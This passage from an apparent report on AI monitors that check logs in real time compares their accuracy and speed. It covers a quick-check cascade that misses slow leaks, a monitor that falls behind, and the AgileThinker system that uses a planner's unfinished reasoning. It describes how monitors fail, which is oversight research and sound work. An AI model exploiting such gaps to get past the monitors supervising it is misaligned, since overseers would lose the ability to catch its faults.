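|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, then answers | 62% | 100% | 8,452 |
| Can answer after any piece | 47% | 59% | 6,641 |
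| Quick check skips pieces that look unimportant | 26% | 66% | 3,686 |
| AsyncLLM | 56% | 55% | 3,837 |

AsyncLLM answered after reading about half the log and got only two fewer of the 34 tasks right than the monitor that read all of it. Under the thinking-time model, its earlier answer is more valuable if a verdict has more than about a 10% chance of expiring during the time saved. With so few tasks, the true difference in accuracy could easily be larger or smaller.

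The monitor with the quick check shows how badly a cascade can fail. The check screened each piece of the log to determine whether the monitor would reason about it, but a slow leak may not be visible in any single piece.

A monitor can fall behind even if it reads and thinks at the same time. At first, the model spent so long on unrelated faults that it fell behind the log, and its accuracy was below 10%. Yakushev and colleagues had to tell it to consider only resource-use problems and keep its reasoning short. They gave the other monitors in the table the same instruction.

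A fast component can also use a slow model's unfinished reasoning, as Sinha and colleagues suggested in 2024. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, using three simple games that keep moving while the player thinks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a slow planner scored 0.92 with time for 32,000 tokens per move but 0.05 with time for only 4,000. A fast player without long reasoning fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones.

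AgileThinker runs the fast player and the planner at the same time. Near the end of each move, the fast player reads the current state of the game and what the planner has written so far. In one game of Snake, the planner was still analysing an old position when it found that the nearest food was a trap. This was still true after the snake had moved, and the fast player used it to choose a safer route. AgileThinker's score fell only to 0.58 under the same time pressure and to 0.50 in the hard games.

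The slow planner scored 0.01 when its reasoning was cut short, in a test where the fast player scored 0.39. This again suggests that an interrupted model may give no usable answer. The fast player also needed enough time. In tests that varied its share of each move, scores were low when it had only 500 tokens and peaked when it had about 2,000 in two of the games and 5,000 in the third.

These systems were playing games, not supervising a policy. Unfinished reasoning is also less reliable than a final answer, because the model may later reach a different conclusion. A monitor could still use it for precautions that are easy to reverse. For example, a drone can slow down as soon as the monitor's early reasoning mentions smoke near the landing site, but permission to land should wait for the complete answer.
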